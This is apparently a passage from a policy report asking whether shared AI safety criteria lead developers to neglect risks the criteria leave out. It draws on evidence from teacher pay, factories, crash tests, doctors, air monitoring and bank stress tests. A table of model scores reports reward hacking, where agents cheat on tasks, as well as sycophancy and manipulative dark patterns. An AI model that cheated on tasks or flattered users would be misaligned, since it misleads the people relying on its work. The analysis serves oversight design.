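The researchers also asked the teachers what they had changed. Three-quarters said they had set more homework because of the programme, but the pupils' answers showed no difference in homework between prize schools and the rest. The teachers' answers alone would have suggested a spillover that did not happen, which is a reason for caution when AI developers describe how their own safety work has changed.

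### Bonuses for Indian teachers

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, reported a larger experiment in 300 government schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools each teacher could earn a bonus for their own pupils' progress, in another 100 the teachers shared a bonus for the whole school's progress, and the remaining 100 had no bonuses. The bonus was 500 rupees (about $11) for each percentage point gained in average maths and language scores, excluding the first five points in the first year. Bonuses averaged about 3% of annual pay.

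After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, which did not count towards their teachers' bonuses. In the first year, schools heard about the science and social studies tests only a week beforehand.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman then looked for the source of the gains in unrewarded subjects. If teachers had put extra effort directly into science, their pupils should have beaten comparison pupils who had made the same progress in maths and language, but they didn't. After adjusting for that progress, the remaining effect of the bonuses was about 0.01 in social studies and −0.05 in science. The gains therefore came through maths and especially language, presumably because children who read better learn more in other lessons. This is the spillover that k represents.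 The −0.05 is only weakly significant, but it may reflect teachers taking time from science, a loss that the spillover more than made up for.

On average, the unrewarded subjects gained about two-thirds as much as the rewarded ones. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) reports on a follow-up that continued the programme for five years in half of the bonus schools. Among pupils who spent all of primary school under individual bonuses, the ratio was about nine-tenths. They gained 0.54 standard deviations in maths and 0.35 in language, the rewarded subjects, and 0.52 in science and 0.30 in social studies, the unrewarded ones.

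Muralidharan and Sundararaman had reasons to expect little harm. A quarter of India's public primary teachers were absent on any given day, and fewer than half were teaching when inspectors visited, so a bonus could increase teachers' total effort instead of shifting it from one subject to another. Preparing students for exams there was also much the same as ordinary good teaching. The first reason could apply to an AI developer that does little safety work of any kind, which Americans for Responsible Innovation believes is increasingly true of the leading companies. The Indian result is a poor guide for a developer whose safety staff are already working as hard as they can.

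### Why the two countries differ

| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Form of reward | Prizes for the best and most improved schools | Cash for each point gained, to a teacher or a whole school |
| Expected duration | Temporary | Likely to continue, but without a guarantee |
| Who ran the rewarded tests | The district, for a fee of about $2 a pupil | Outside teams who came to the school |
| Unrewarded tests | Same subjects, mostly in another format | Science and social studies |

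Glewwe and colleagues compared their results with the early Indian ones and found it hard to say whether the difference came from the context, the measurements or the programmes. The Indian data suggest that the form of the reward matters. After two years, pupils whose teachers earned individual bonuses were 0.28 standard deviations ahead of pupils in the comparison schools, while those whose teachers shared a bonus were 0.15 ahead. After five years, Muralidharan found no significant gain for pupils who had spent all of primary school under shared bonuses. The Kenyan teachers could win rewards only as a school. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a weak, shared reward may lead teachers to choose easy actions that raise their score on the formula, while a strong individual reward may persuade them to teach better.

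The Kenyan formula also let teachers gain points without teaching anything. On most papers, an absent pupil counted as scoring 15 out of 100, while a pupil who guessed every answer would score about 25. A teacher could therefore gain about ten points by getting a pupil who would have been absent to turn up and guess. The Indian formula penalised absence too, but about the same proportion of pupils missed the tests in bonus and comparison schools, so the gains there came from better answers.

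The two experiments also measured different things. Kenya's second-year exams covered English and maths, which the prizes rewarded, so they mostly test for bad measurement by showing whether the measured gains were real. India's science test covered a subject that earned no payment, so it tests for the effects of omission and is closer to the question of what happens to uncovered risks. The nearest equivalents in Kenya are attendance, homework and dropping out, none of which changed. Chance may explain some of the remaining difference, because the top of the Kenyan confidence interval is about equal to India's gain in science, although India's gain in social studies is well above it.

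If AI criteria are easy to satisfy, as the Kenyan formula was, they may do little to reduce uncovered risks but also take little effort away from them. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention two American experiments, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay had no effect on learning. An incentive that weak would probably draw little effort from other work. The Indian result would carry over only if work on the covered risks built something as widely useful as reading, such as good monitoring of everything a model does.

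### Output and quality in Chinese factories

The clearest evidence of crowding out comes from five firms in Fujian, China, that made clocks, alarms and satellite navigation devices. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) chose simple jobs, such as packaging, in which the firm counted each worker's output but inspected no more than 5% of the units for quality and did not record who had made them. For the experiment, Hong and colleagues secretly had every unit inspected and traced to its maker.

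The 126 workers first worked normally for three to eight hours. Each then worked one round, usually a day, with a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and another with only a letter encouraging hard work. Half had the bonus round first. The target was on average 24% above normal output, and in one session the bonus came to about 40% of a day's pay.

Output was 16.2% higher with the bonus than with the letter alone, and the defect rate was 72.4% higher. The second figure overstates the increase because it comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, in which an hour without defects, as in about a quarter of the observations, counts as an extremely low value. The raw average rose from 1.2% of possible defects to 1.6%, and the output of sound units still went up. But quality clearly fell, although nobody had told the workers to care less about it.

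In the three firms where workers earned a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29% and the defect rate by 97%. In the two firms that already paid by the piece, output rose by only 3.7% and defects did not rise significantly. The journal version (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports the same result. The researchers suggest that piece-rate workers were already working near their limit, so another reward for quantity could have little effect.

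By analogy, if customers, insurers or an earlier law already push a developer hard on bioweapons, it might barely react to one more overseer with the same criteria. The effect on other risks would come mostly from the first serious penalty. As in the theory, this effect would occur mainly among conscientious developers, whose position resembles that of the flat-wage workers.

Most earlier studies had found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues think this is because the employer could usually see the unrewarded work and workers expected to go on dealing with the same employer. They cite a trial in which the *Journal of Public Economics* paid its referees to report on time. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know them, became slightly shorter. An earlier bonus experiment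 in one of the same Chinese factories used tasks whose quality managers could see, and it also found no loss.

Hong and colleagues therefore advise employers who can't reward every part of a job to observe the unrewarded parts and perhaps publish the results. This may be the most useful idea in these experiments for AI overseers, because publishing how models perform on risks that the shared criteria don't cover takes much less effort than regulating those risks. It works only for risks that have a test.

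### Students in a Munich laboratory

Fehr and Schmidt (2004), in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, tried another remedy, letting the employer judge the work as a whole. Students played employers and employees, with a new partner in each of ten rounds. The employee chose an effort from 1 to 10 on each of two tasks. The employer earned ten times the product of the two efforts, so twelve units of effort were worth 360 tokens if split evenly but only 200 if split ten to two.

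The employer could see the worker's effort on both tasks but could write a binding contract only about the first. It could offer either a piece rate on that task or a fixed wage with a promised bonus that it did not have to pay.

Under the piece rate, employees put an average effort of 8.95 into the first task and 2.75 into the second. Under the bonus, they put about 6 into each. Total effort was almost the same, at 11.70 and 12.05, so the piece rate shifted about three units of effort from the second task to the first without increasing the total. Employers earned an average of 67 tokens with the piece rate and 237 with the bonus. Most seem to have expected this, since 267 of the 330 offers were for bonuses.

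Discretion also had drawbacks. Of the 175 employees with bonus contracts whose total effort was at least 10, 45 received no bonus, and a quarter of all employees with bonus contracts put in the minimum effort on both tasks. The comparison is also weaker than in the field experiments, because employers chose which contract to offer and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The experiment cannot show whether two kinds of work compete, because Fehr and Schmidt built the competition in by making effort cost the employee the same on either task, which is the c = 1 case of the model. It does show that when tasks compete this strongly, people shift their effort toward the one that pays, and that someone who sees all the work and can reward it as a whole may keep it balanced. An auditor with wide access to a developer, as Brundage and colleagues propose, could do this for some risks, though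 with less information than the Munich employers, who knew the exact effort on both tasks.

### Scores across AI models

For AI, k depends partly on how models learn. Training a model to refuse requests about weapons might also make it more careful about fraud, or it might affect only the subjects and languages in the training examples. To measure this directly, a researcher would give safety training to one of two copies of a model, then test both on harms and languages that the training left out. Comparing finished models from different companies gives weaker evidence, because the models differ in much more than their safety training.

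The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* allows a comparison of that weaker kind. In it, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, has published safety results for 78 models. It writes its own tests and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. It groups the results into four catastrophic risks (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five general ones (security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias). The catastrophic group is close to the European list, minus cyber offence, and much of the general group lies outside the shared criteria.

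These are the headline scores from the four newest reports, all from November 2026. Lower is better.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking | Sycophancy | Dark patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | – | – | 18.6% | 17.0% | 30.7% |

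The two misuse scores are the chance that a single attempt gets past the model's safeguards. The reward hacking score is the share of runs in which a model working as an agent cheated on an ordinary task. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and dark patterns are tactics that manipulate them.

The first three models rank in the same order on all three measures they share, so a model that resists weapons requests well also seems to cheat less. But these models come from only two companies, and if the scores were unrelated, one company would still beat the other on all three measures a quarter of the time. Gray Swan also classifies reward hacking as loss of control, which the shared criteria cover, so the agreement is between two covered risks. Sycophancy and dark patterns are closer to the risks the criteria leave out, but the only model with headline scores for them has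 none for chemical or biological misuse.

Models from the same company don't always behave alike either. Google DeepMind's two models, whose reports are six days apart, differ more on reward hacking than Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra do.

Even a much larger comparison would not show whether checks on weapons help or harm work on other risks, because developers differ in how much they care about safety and how much money they have for it. Suppose three developers' own motive for reducing each risk, b, is 1, 2 and 3. The risks compete for all three (c = 0.5), and an overseer then adds a reward of 0.5 for covered work only.

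| Developer's own motive (b) | No checks: covered / uncovered work | With checks: covered / uncovered work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 1.33 / 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.33 / 1.33 | 2 / 1 |
| 3 | 2 / 2 | 2.67 / 1.67 |

With the checks in force, the developer that does most on the covered risk also does most on the uncovered one, and the correlation is perfect. Yet the checks have cut uncovered work by 0.33 at every developer. A reader who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that safety work on weapons spreads to everything else. A negative correlation could mislead in the opposite direction, since it could simply mean that developers specialise in different risks. Comparing the same developers before and after the checks would be more informative.

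### From workers to companies

A teacher or a packer has fixed hours, so some competition between tasks is nearly unavoidable, whereas a company can hire more people. The Chinese bonus lasted about a day for each worker, too short for anyone to reorganise their work, and it produced the clearest loss. The Indian programme ran for up to five years and produced the largest spillovers. This fits the expectation that crowding out is worst just after new criteria arrive, but the two experiments differ in almost every other way, and their length may have little to do with the difference in results.

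The rewards also differ from those AI developers face. Indian teachers and Chinese packers earned more for each further point or unit, with no cap. An AI developer that has met a threshold usually gains little by doing more. Such bonuses are probably a stronger incentive than most safety criteria, so the factory result may overstate the danger.

A legal fine would also fall on the company, while the researcher who chooses its next project may care about publications, colleagues or a promotion. Rewards may weaken when they are spread across a group. In India, shared bonuses did less for the rewarded subjects than individual bonuses did. But those groups had only about three teachers, while a company can have thousands of employees, and its executives can move staff between teams in a way that head teachers in Andhra Pradesh could not.

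None of the four experiments tests for the system-level gap. In each one, everyone who faced an incentive faced it for the same task or subjects, so the results can't show whether more varied incentives would have left different things undone. Testing that would require randomly assigning developers to several overseers with different lists of criteria, and there are too few frontier developers for that.

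Experiments on models could determine k for particular harms, but they would not show how managers allocate their budgets. A developer that learned its safety work on weapons also prevents fraud might assign fewer people to preventing fraud, or might keep them all.

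## Regulated industries: crash tests, medical targets and air monitors

Carmakers divide their engineers among many dangers, including some that no one tests for, much as AI developers divide their safety staff. Outsiders can check the results more easily for cars than for AI, because they can buy a car and crash it in a way that no rating has required.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by car insurers, has rated crash protection since 1995. Carmakers don't have to pass its tests, which go beyond what the law requires, but they redesign their vehicles to earn good ratings.

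### One side of the car

In the first IIHS frontal test, the moderate-overlap test, a car travelling at 40 mph hits a barrier with 40% of its width, on the driver's side. By 2012 virtually all new vehicles did well in it, yet drivers were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of well-rated vehicles were small-overlap crashes. In these, only the front corner hits another vehicle, a tree or a pole, and the car's main structure absorbs little of the force. In 2012 IIHS added a small-overlap test, which uses 25% of the vehicle's width, also on the driver's side. At first only about 10% of the vehicles tested earned a good rating, and 40% earned a poor one.

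Carmakers responded quickly. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports that by June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. But IIHS engineers had noticed that some vehicles had new reinforcements only on the driver side. They ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. In the table, intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit.

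| Model | Passenger-side rating | Compared with the driver-side test |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical structure, but a dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
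| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more, and the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more, and the door opened |

Only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides when engineers removed the bumper covers. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side. An inspection can't reveal that difference, so finding the weakness required a crash test.

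The shared test gave every maker the same reason to skimp on the passenger side, but only four of the seven did. The differences between sides for the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be normal variation between tests, and the Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides. Seven SUVs are too few to show how common such skimping was among the 97 redesigned vehicles.

This looks like relative neglect rather than crowding out, though there is no direct comparison because nobody had run the passenger-side test before 2012. *The New York Times* reported in *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show* (2016) that the RAV4 had earned a poor rating on the driver's side in 2013, and that Toyota then strengthened that side but not the passenger side. The passenger side of the 2015 model was about as weak as the driver's side had been before Toyota acted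 on the test, so it seems to have stayed as it was while the driver's side improved.

Toyota said it had taken "immediate steps" on the driver's side instead of waiting to re-engineer both sides. Other makers told IIHS that fixing one side first let them improve more models, and IIHS had encouraged this for a while. The reasoning is sound when engineers are scarce. A maker with time for ten fixes can protect the drivers of ten models, or the drivers and front passengers of five. If the models sell equally well and the seats are equally dangerous, the first choice protects more people, because every car has a driver and many have no passenger.

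### Why the older test protected both sides

IIHS also ran the older moderate-overlap test on the passenger side of two of the seven SUVs, the symmetrical-looking CR-V and the lopsided RAV4, which had come out worst in the other passenger-side test. Both did about as well as they had on the driver's side and would have earned good ratings.

Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the research, attributed this to testing abroad. Many models are sold worldwide, and in countries where people drive on the left, testers run the moderate-overlap test on the right side of the car, which is the driver's side there and the passenger's side in America. A maker that wants good ratings in both kinds of country has to strengthen both sides. Mueller said there was no such incentive with the small-overlap test "because we're the only organization conducting the test".

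This is the closest thing in the crash-test record to a comparison between shared and varied criteria. The foreign testers covered what IIHS missed by running nearly the same test from the other side, although they hadn't set out to protect American passengers and didn't have a longer list of dangers. Varied oversight may therefore take less effort than the twelve-risk example in the theory section suggests, since overseers can share a test and vary the conditions in which they run it. For instance, two AI evaluators could run the same test for dangerous advice in different languages.

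The evidence for Mueller's explanation is thin, though. It rests on two cars, and the tests differ in other ways that could explain some or all of the difference in results. In 2016 the moderate-overlap test was 21 years old and the small-overlap test only four, so makers had had several design generations to build moderate-overlap protection into both sides. A moderate-overlap crash also engages more of a car's main structure, which may be similar on both sides regardless of how it is tested.

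A later case in China supports the point that a second overseer with a different test can expose what the first one missed. Motor1 reported that Volkswagen's Chinese Passat passed the government's test, in which 40% of the front strikes the barrier. An insurance industry body then ran a 25% test and rated the car poor because the pillar beside the windscreen folded. Reuters reported in *Wolfsburg, we have a problem* (2021) that Volkswagen's managers recognised the problem in December 2019. After a public outcry, the company sent engineers to China, who concluded that the car needed extra material at the front. The 25% test had existed in the United States since 2012, and the 2017 Passat sold there, a different design with the same name, already had a good driver-side rating.

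IIHS picked the side at random in its roof-strength test, so makers had to reinforce both. Mays (2015), in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, reported that IIHS was considering the same approach for small-overlap crashes. By Lazear's argument about secret tests, random selection would have worked only if the fix was cheap enough. A maker that strengthened neither side would certainly fail, one that strengthened only the left would have an even chance of failing, and one that strengthened both would pass. If each side's fix cost more than half of what a bad rating costs, the maker would do best to strengthen neither.

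### What happened after IIHS tested the other side

IIHS chose an announced test. It began rating passenger-side protection in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its 2018 top award. The first group, 13 midsize cars, did much better than the seven SUVs had. According to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), all 13 had good driver-side ratings. On the passenger side, 10 were good, one was acceptable and two were marginal. The main remaining weakness was the airbags, since none of the cars had a marginal or poor structure.

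Some makers had evidently started work before any rating depended on it. Mueller thought they had noticed when IIHS published its 2016 results and said it was considering a new requirement. Some of the improvement probably had another cause, since many of the new passenger airbags also seemed designed for a test the US government was considering. Older designs took longer to change. Subaru's Outback earned a good passenger-side rating, but its Forester kept its marginal one through the 2018 model year.

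By 2023, about a decade after the first small-overlap test, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned good ratings on both sides. Cars sold in the meantime with a weak right-hand side can stay on the road for many years. Nobody knows how many people that weakness has harmed. More than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, but the records don't show how many of them died in small-overlap crashes.

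The narrow test appears to have saved drivers' lives. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, calculated driver deaths per involvement in a police-reported frontal crash, adjusting for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 11% for vehicles rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, though the 5% was not statistically significant. These figures cover all frontal crashes, so the benefit in small-overlap crashes alone is probably larger. But people who buy well-rated cars may also drive more carefully, and the adjustments may not fully account for that.

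### The back seat

The moderate-overlap test itself had a gap that lasted much longer. From 1995 it used one dummy, in the driver's seat, and front-seat protection improved greatly. Carmakers strengthened the passenger compartment and improved the airbags. They also added seat belts that tighten at the start of a crash and then loosen slightly to reduce the force on the chest, but rarely fitted them in the back.

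In 2022 IIHS added a dummy the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old child behind the driver. *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (IIHS, 2022) reports that all 15 small SUVs tested earned good ratings by the old criteria, but only two did by the new ones. Of the rest, one was acceptable, three were marginal and nine were poor. Midsize SUVs tested in March 2023 did only a little better, with four good ratings out of 13. The gap in rear-seat protection was closer to industry-wide than the one on the passenger side.

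Crash records led IIHS to examine back-seat protection. In vehicles from model year 2007 onwards, people wearing seat belts in the back are 46% more likely to suffer a fatal injury than those in the front. According to IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* (2023), the gap arose because restraints improved only in the front, not because the back seat became less safe.

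A rough calculation shows how a gap this large can open without anyone being worse off. IIHS estimates that drivers in most vehicles are nearly 50% less likely to be killed in a frontal crash than 25 years earlier. If today's front-seat risk is 100, the rear risk is 146 and the old front-seat risk was about 200. If the rear risk never changed, the back seat used to be about 27% safer than the front and became more dangerous only because the front improved. The two statistics cover different groups of people, so the 27% is only an illustration, but it agrees with IIHS's account that rear passengers used to be substantially safer.

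In the report's terms, this is relative neglect, not crowding out, because the evidence doesn't show that the front-seat test left rear passengers worse off than they would have been without it. It may have done so if engineers working on front-seat ratings would otherwise have put the new belts in the back seats too. IIHS's figures can't rule that out, because there is no comparable car industry that went without the test.

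Once the rear dummy counted toward the rating, the gap began to close within a few years. Michigan Public's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be* (2026) reports that the Hyundai Sonata earned the lowest rating in 2023. The 2025 model earned the highest after Hyundai added rear seat belts that tighten in a crash and then give. The technology already existed, so this was easier than it would be for an AI developer to reduce a harm that nobody knows how to prevent. Some vehicles still lag. IIHS (2026) now requires a good result in the updated test for either of its awards, and no minivan had earned one by March.

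### British family doctors

Carmakers chose where to add protection and left the untested parts of the car much as they were. Doctors have to spend effort on every patient, every day, so an incentive could more easily take effort away from work it doesn't cover.

In 2004 the British government introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which linked up to 25% of family doctors' income to 76 clinical targets and 70 targets for organisation and patients' experience. Practices earned points based on the share of eligible patients who received, for example, a blood pressure check. On most targets they earned nothing until they had reached 40% of eligible patients, and on every target they earned nothing more above an upper limit. In 2007 a practice could earn about £31,000 per doctor. These lower and upper limits make the scheme more like AI safety thresholds than the uncapped bonuses for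 Indian teachers were.

Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, examined the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. From 428 published indicators of good care, they kept 42 that had stable guidelines and usable data. The financial incentive scheme rewarded 23 of these but not the other 19. For each of the 42, they projected forward the trend from the three years to spring 2003 and compared it with what doctors did in the first and third years of the scheme. They left out patients who had another condition for which the same activity was rewarded.

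| Activities | Number | First year, compared with trend | Third year, compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded measurement, such as checking cholesterol | 17 | 17 above | 10 above, 5 below |
| Rewarded prescribing | 6 | 5 above | 4 above, 1 below |
| Unrewarded measurement | 9 | 2 above, 1 below | 1 above, 7 below |
| Unrewarded prescribing | 10 | 2 above, 3 below | 1 above, 4 below |

The counts include only statistically significant differences. In the first year, rewarded activities rose above trend by up to 38 percentage points. The largest gains were mostly in recording whether patients smoked, a simple task that practices reported on themselves. Unrewarded activities showed no overall effect. By the third year, unrewarded measurement was 5.6 percentage points below trend and unrewarded prescribing was also significantly below trend, though results varied widely between activities.

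Unrewarded care still improved in absolute terms. Among patients with coronary heart disease, for example, the share with a recorded blood sugar test rose from 53% in the year to spring 2003 to 86% four years later. Had the earlier trend continued, it would have passed 95%. A shortfall like this counts as crowding out even though more patients got the test.

The comparison with the earlier trend is the weak part of the study. The government introduced the scheme nationwide at once, so Doran and colleagues had no practices without it to compare against and could not test whether the old trends would have continued. They checked their method on the years before the scheme, using the first two to predict the third, and found only small errors, but predicting one year ahead is easier than predicting four.

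By the third year, six of the 23 rewarded activities were also below trend, which suggests that the projections were too high. Doctors were being paid for these activities, so neglect is an unlikely explanation. Practices may have been close to the highest rate they could achieve, or they may have stopped trying once they reached the upper limit for payment. The first of these possibilities could also apply to unrewarded activities where progress had been quick and was bound to slow down.

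Unrewarded care held up in the first year, when rewarded care grew most, and fell behind later, when rewarded care had levelled off. If rewarded work crowds out unrewarded work by taking time from it, the loss should have been greatest in that first year, just after the new criteria arrived. One possible explanation is that doctors adjusted their habits over a few years in response to computer prompts about rewarded activities during consultations. The later shortfall could also come from errors in the projection, which grow the further ahead it runs.

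On balance, the study offers some evidence of a small crowding-out effect, weaker than the 5.6 points alone suggest. Other research on the scheme also found benefits beyond its targets. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, a 2025 systematic review, reports some evidence that when practices were paid to do something for one group of patients, such as recording risk factors or giving advice on quitting smoking, they also did more of it for others. The review also cites a survey in which patients reported slightly worse continuity of care after the scheme began.

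Research on English hospitals is just as divided. *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care* describes a study in which an incentive scheme's early reduction in deaths faded, possibly because the improvements had spread to conditions outside the scheme. *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives*, a 2025 study, instead found a small rise in deaths among patients the scheme did not target, which was large enough to cancel the scheme's gains but not statistically significant. Part of the rise came from hospitals moving untargeted patients to different doctors and specialties. The equivalent at an AI company would be handing a risk outside the shared criteria to another team, which might do the work less well even with the same number of people.

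### Air on unmonitored days

American air quality rules provide a clearer comparison than the doctors' scheme, because the checks happen only on some days. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency sets limits on fine particles in outdoor air, and counties that exceed them face costly restrictions on industry. To save money, many monitoring sites take a sample only every sixth day, which costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with about $41,000 for daily sampling. The agency publishes the sampling calendar in advance.

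*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites where monitors ran every sixth day. Particulate pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when the county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when its air had recently been clean.

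Nothing in nature follows a six-day cycle, so the schedule is the likely cause, and Zou's checks support this. The gap did not appear around sites with daily monitoring. It also did not appear around more than 800 sites that sampled hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day schedule, but had no legal limit to enforce. At 490 sites that closed, the gap was about 2.1% before closure and disappeared afterwards. With sampling every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant.

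Part of the response came from local governments, which can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. They were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied, so factories or other polluters must have contributed too. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product plants, which usually run well below capacity and can easily shift production between days.

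When monitoring sites closed, pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had apparently cleaned up for the monitored days without moving the pollution to the rest of the week. The unmonitored days therefore suffered relative neglect rather than crowding out, like the back seat in crash tests.

Zou's case, however, is only partly about omission. It is also a case of bad measurement, because the legal limit applies to the air on all days and the sampled days made the air look cleaner to the regulator than it usually was. The case bears on shared criteria mainly by showing how precisely people can limit their effort to what an overseer checks. Polluters did this most where a bad reading would have had consequences for them and where they could easily adjust production.

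### Harms that are hard to count

In all three industries, researchers found the neglect by using a measurement that nobody's reward depended on: a crash on the untested side, old patient records, or a satellite. IIHS also uses such measurements to decide what to test. It chose its tests from research on which crashes kill and injure the most people, and began its ratings to fill gaps in government testing (IIHS, 2025). The government already ran full-width frontal crashes, so IIHS tested offset ones. The government rated how likely vehicles were to roll over, so IIHS tested whether the roof would hold if they did. IIHS also drops tests that have served their purpose, as it did with roof strength in 2022, after a similar federal standard had come into force. Gasser and colleagues' renewal rule for AI evaluation frameworks has a similar aim.

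IIHS can work this way because a death in a crash is easy to count. The police record the crash, and the make of car and the victim's seat are known. Even so, IIHS took 27 years after its first moderate-overlap test to add a dummy in the back seat, and the federal databases still lack the detail to identify small-overlap crashes.

AI overseers have much less evidence to work with. A user who becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot may never report it, and there is no agreed point at which dependence begins. A job applicant sees only their own rejection, so discrimination by hiring software shows up only when someone compares the results for thousands of people. Fraud victims know how much they lost but often can't tell whether the criminal used AI, let alone which model. Some of these harms could in principle be counted from developers' records of what users ask and how often they return,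 but an overseer can't buy those records the way IIHS can buy a car.

The dangers on the shared list are hard to count for a different reason. Mass-casualty biological attacks are so rare that no one could show that AI models with better results on a bioweapons test lead to fewer deaths, as Teoh and Monfort did for cars in the small-overlap test. Overseers therefore have to rely on expert judgement both for the risks they include and for those they leave out. In the twelve-risk example, a shared list did better than divided attention only if it included most of the worst dangers. Even with crash records to show when its list was wrong, IIHS took years to correct it.

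IIHS also had time to learn from its mistakes, because a weak passenger side in one maker's SUV does not make competitors' cars less safe. The harm builds up crash by crash and leaves a record, whereas banks that hold the same risky assets can fail together.

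## Banks under a common stress test

Since the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has used stress tests to estimate whether large banks would still have enough capital in a severe recession. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Retail Banker International describes the 2026 test, in which 32 banks faced a hypothetical deep global recession with trouble in commercial property, housing and corporate debt. The Fed estimates each bank's losses, revenue and capital over two years. A bank whose capital would fall from 8% to 6% of its risk-adjusted assets loses two percentage points. A bank that would end up below the legal minimum faces limits on its dividends, and the stigma of failing may hurt it more than those limits.

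Every bank faces the same core scenario, and the Fed runs the same models on all of them, so two banks with identical assets and capital get the same result. This makes banking the closest parallel to several AI developers working to shared criteria. Banking is easier to study, because banks report what they lend and their shares trade every day.

### A risk outside the scenario

*United They Fall* (Gandhi and Purnanandam, 2021) models a bank that divides its money between two assets. Each asset is exposed to the economy, which the test covers, and to a separate risk that the test leaves out and only the bank knows about. Banks differ in skill, so one earns more from the first asset and another from the second. Without a test, a bank limits its total risk. Under the test, it instead limits its losses in an imagined recession, which gives it more reason to favour the hidden risk over the one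 the test covers.

In an invented example, $100 of business loans would lose $10 in the test's scenario, while $100 of specialist bonds would lose only $4. Ordinary economic ups and downs move the loans by $5 in a typical year and the bonds by $2. Hidden risks add a typical movement of $2 to the loans and $8 to the bonds, so the bonds are riskier overall. Two banks start with different mixes of loans and bonds, and the test leads both to shift towards bonds.

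| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| First bank: loans / bonds | 80% / 20% | 40% / 60% |
| Second bank: loans / bonds | 20% / 80% | 10% / 90% |
| Loss in the scenario per $100, first / second bank | $8.80 / $5.20 | $6.40 / $4.60 |
| Typical yearly movement per $100, first / second bank | $4.90 / $6.90 | $5.80 / $7.60 |
| Correlation between the two banks' returns | 0.65 | 0.96 |

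Both banks do better on the test, yet both are riskier than before, and they now gain and lose money at almost the same times. (A correlation of 1 would mean that their returns move in lockstep, and 0 that they are unrelated.)

Gandhi and Purnanandam don't claim that a common stress test must make banks more alike. If the tested part of the economy varies little, banks may not shift their money far enough for that to happen. The shift is larger when the test is harder to pass. Even so, the problem in their model is worse than crowding out, because a bank earns a return on the hidden risk and so has a reason to seek more of it. An AI developer that neglects an uncovered risk usually just saves staff time. Some uncovered AI risks are profitable, though. For example, a chatbot that encourages emotional dependence may keep more subscribers.

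### Why bank shares began to move together

To see whether real banks had become more alike, Gandhi and Purnanandam took the daily returns on bank shares, removed the part that follows the whole stock market, and averaged the correlation between every pair of banks. The average was at most 0.10 from 1987 to 2008 and between 0.10 and 0.15 from 2009 to 2013, and it reached about 0.40 by the end of 2019. Insurers, brokers and firms in 12 other industries showed no such rise.

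The increase began around 2013, when the Fed held its first formal test under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the crisis. But much else happened to banks in those years, so Gandhi and Purnanandam compared 50 banks that had to take the test, generally those with more than $10 billion of assets, with 172 smaller banks that didn't. They subtracted the rise in correlation among the smaller banks from the rise among the tested banks, a method called difference-in-differences. If the correlation would otherwise have changed equally in both groups, the difference is the effect of the test.

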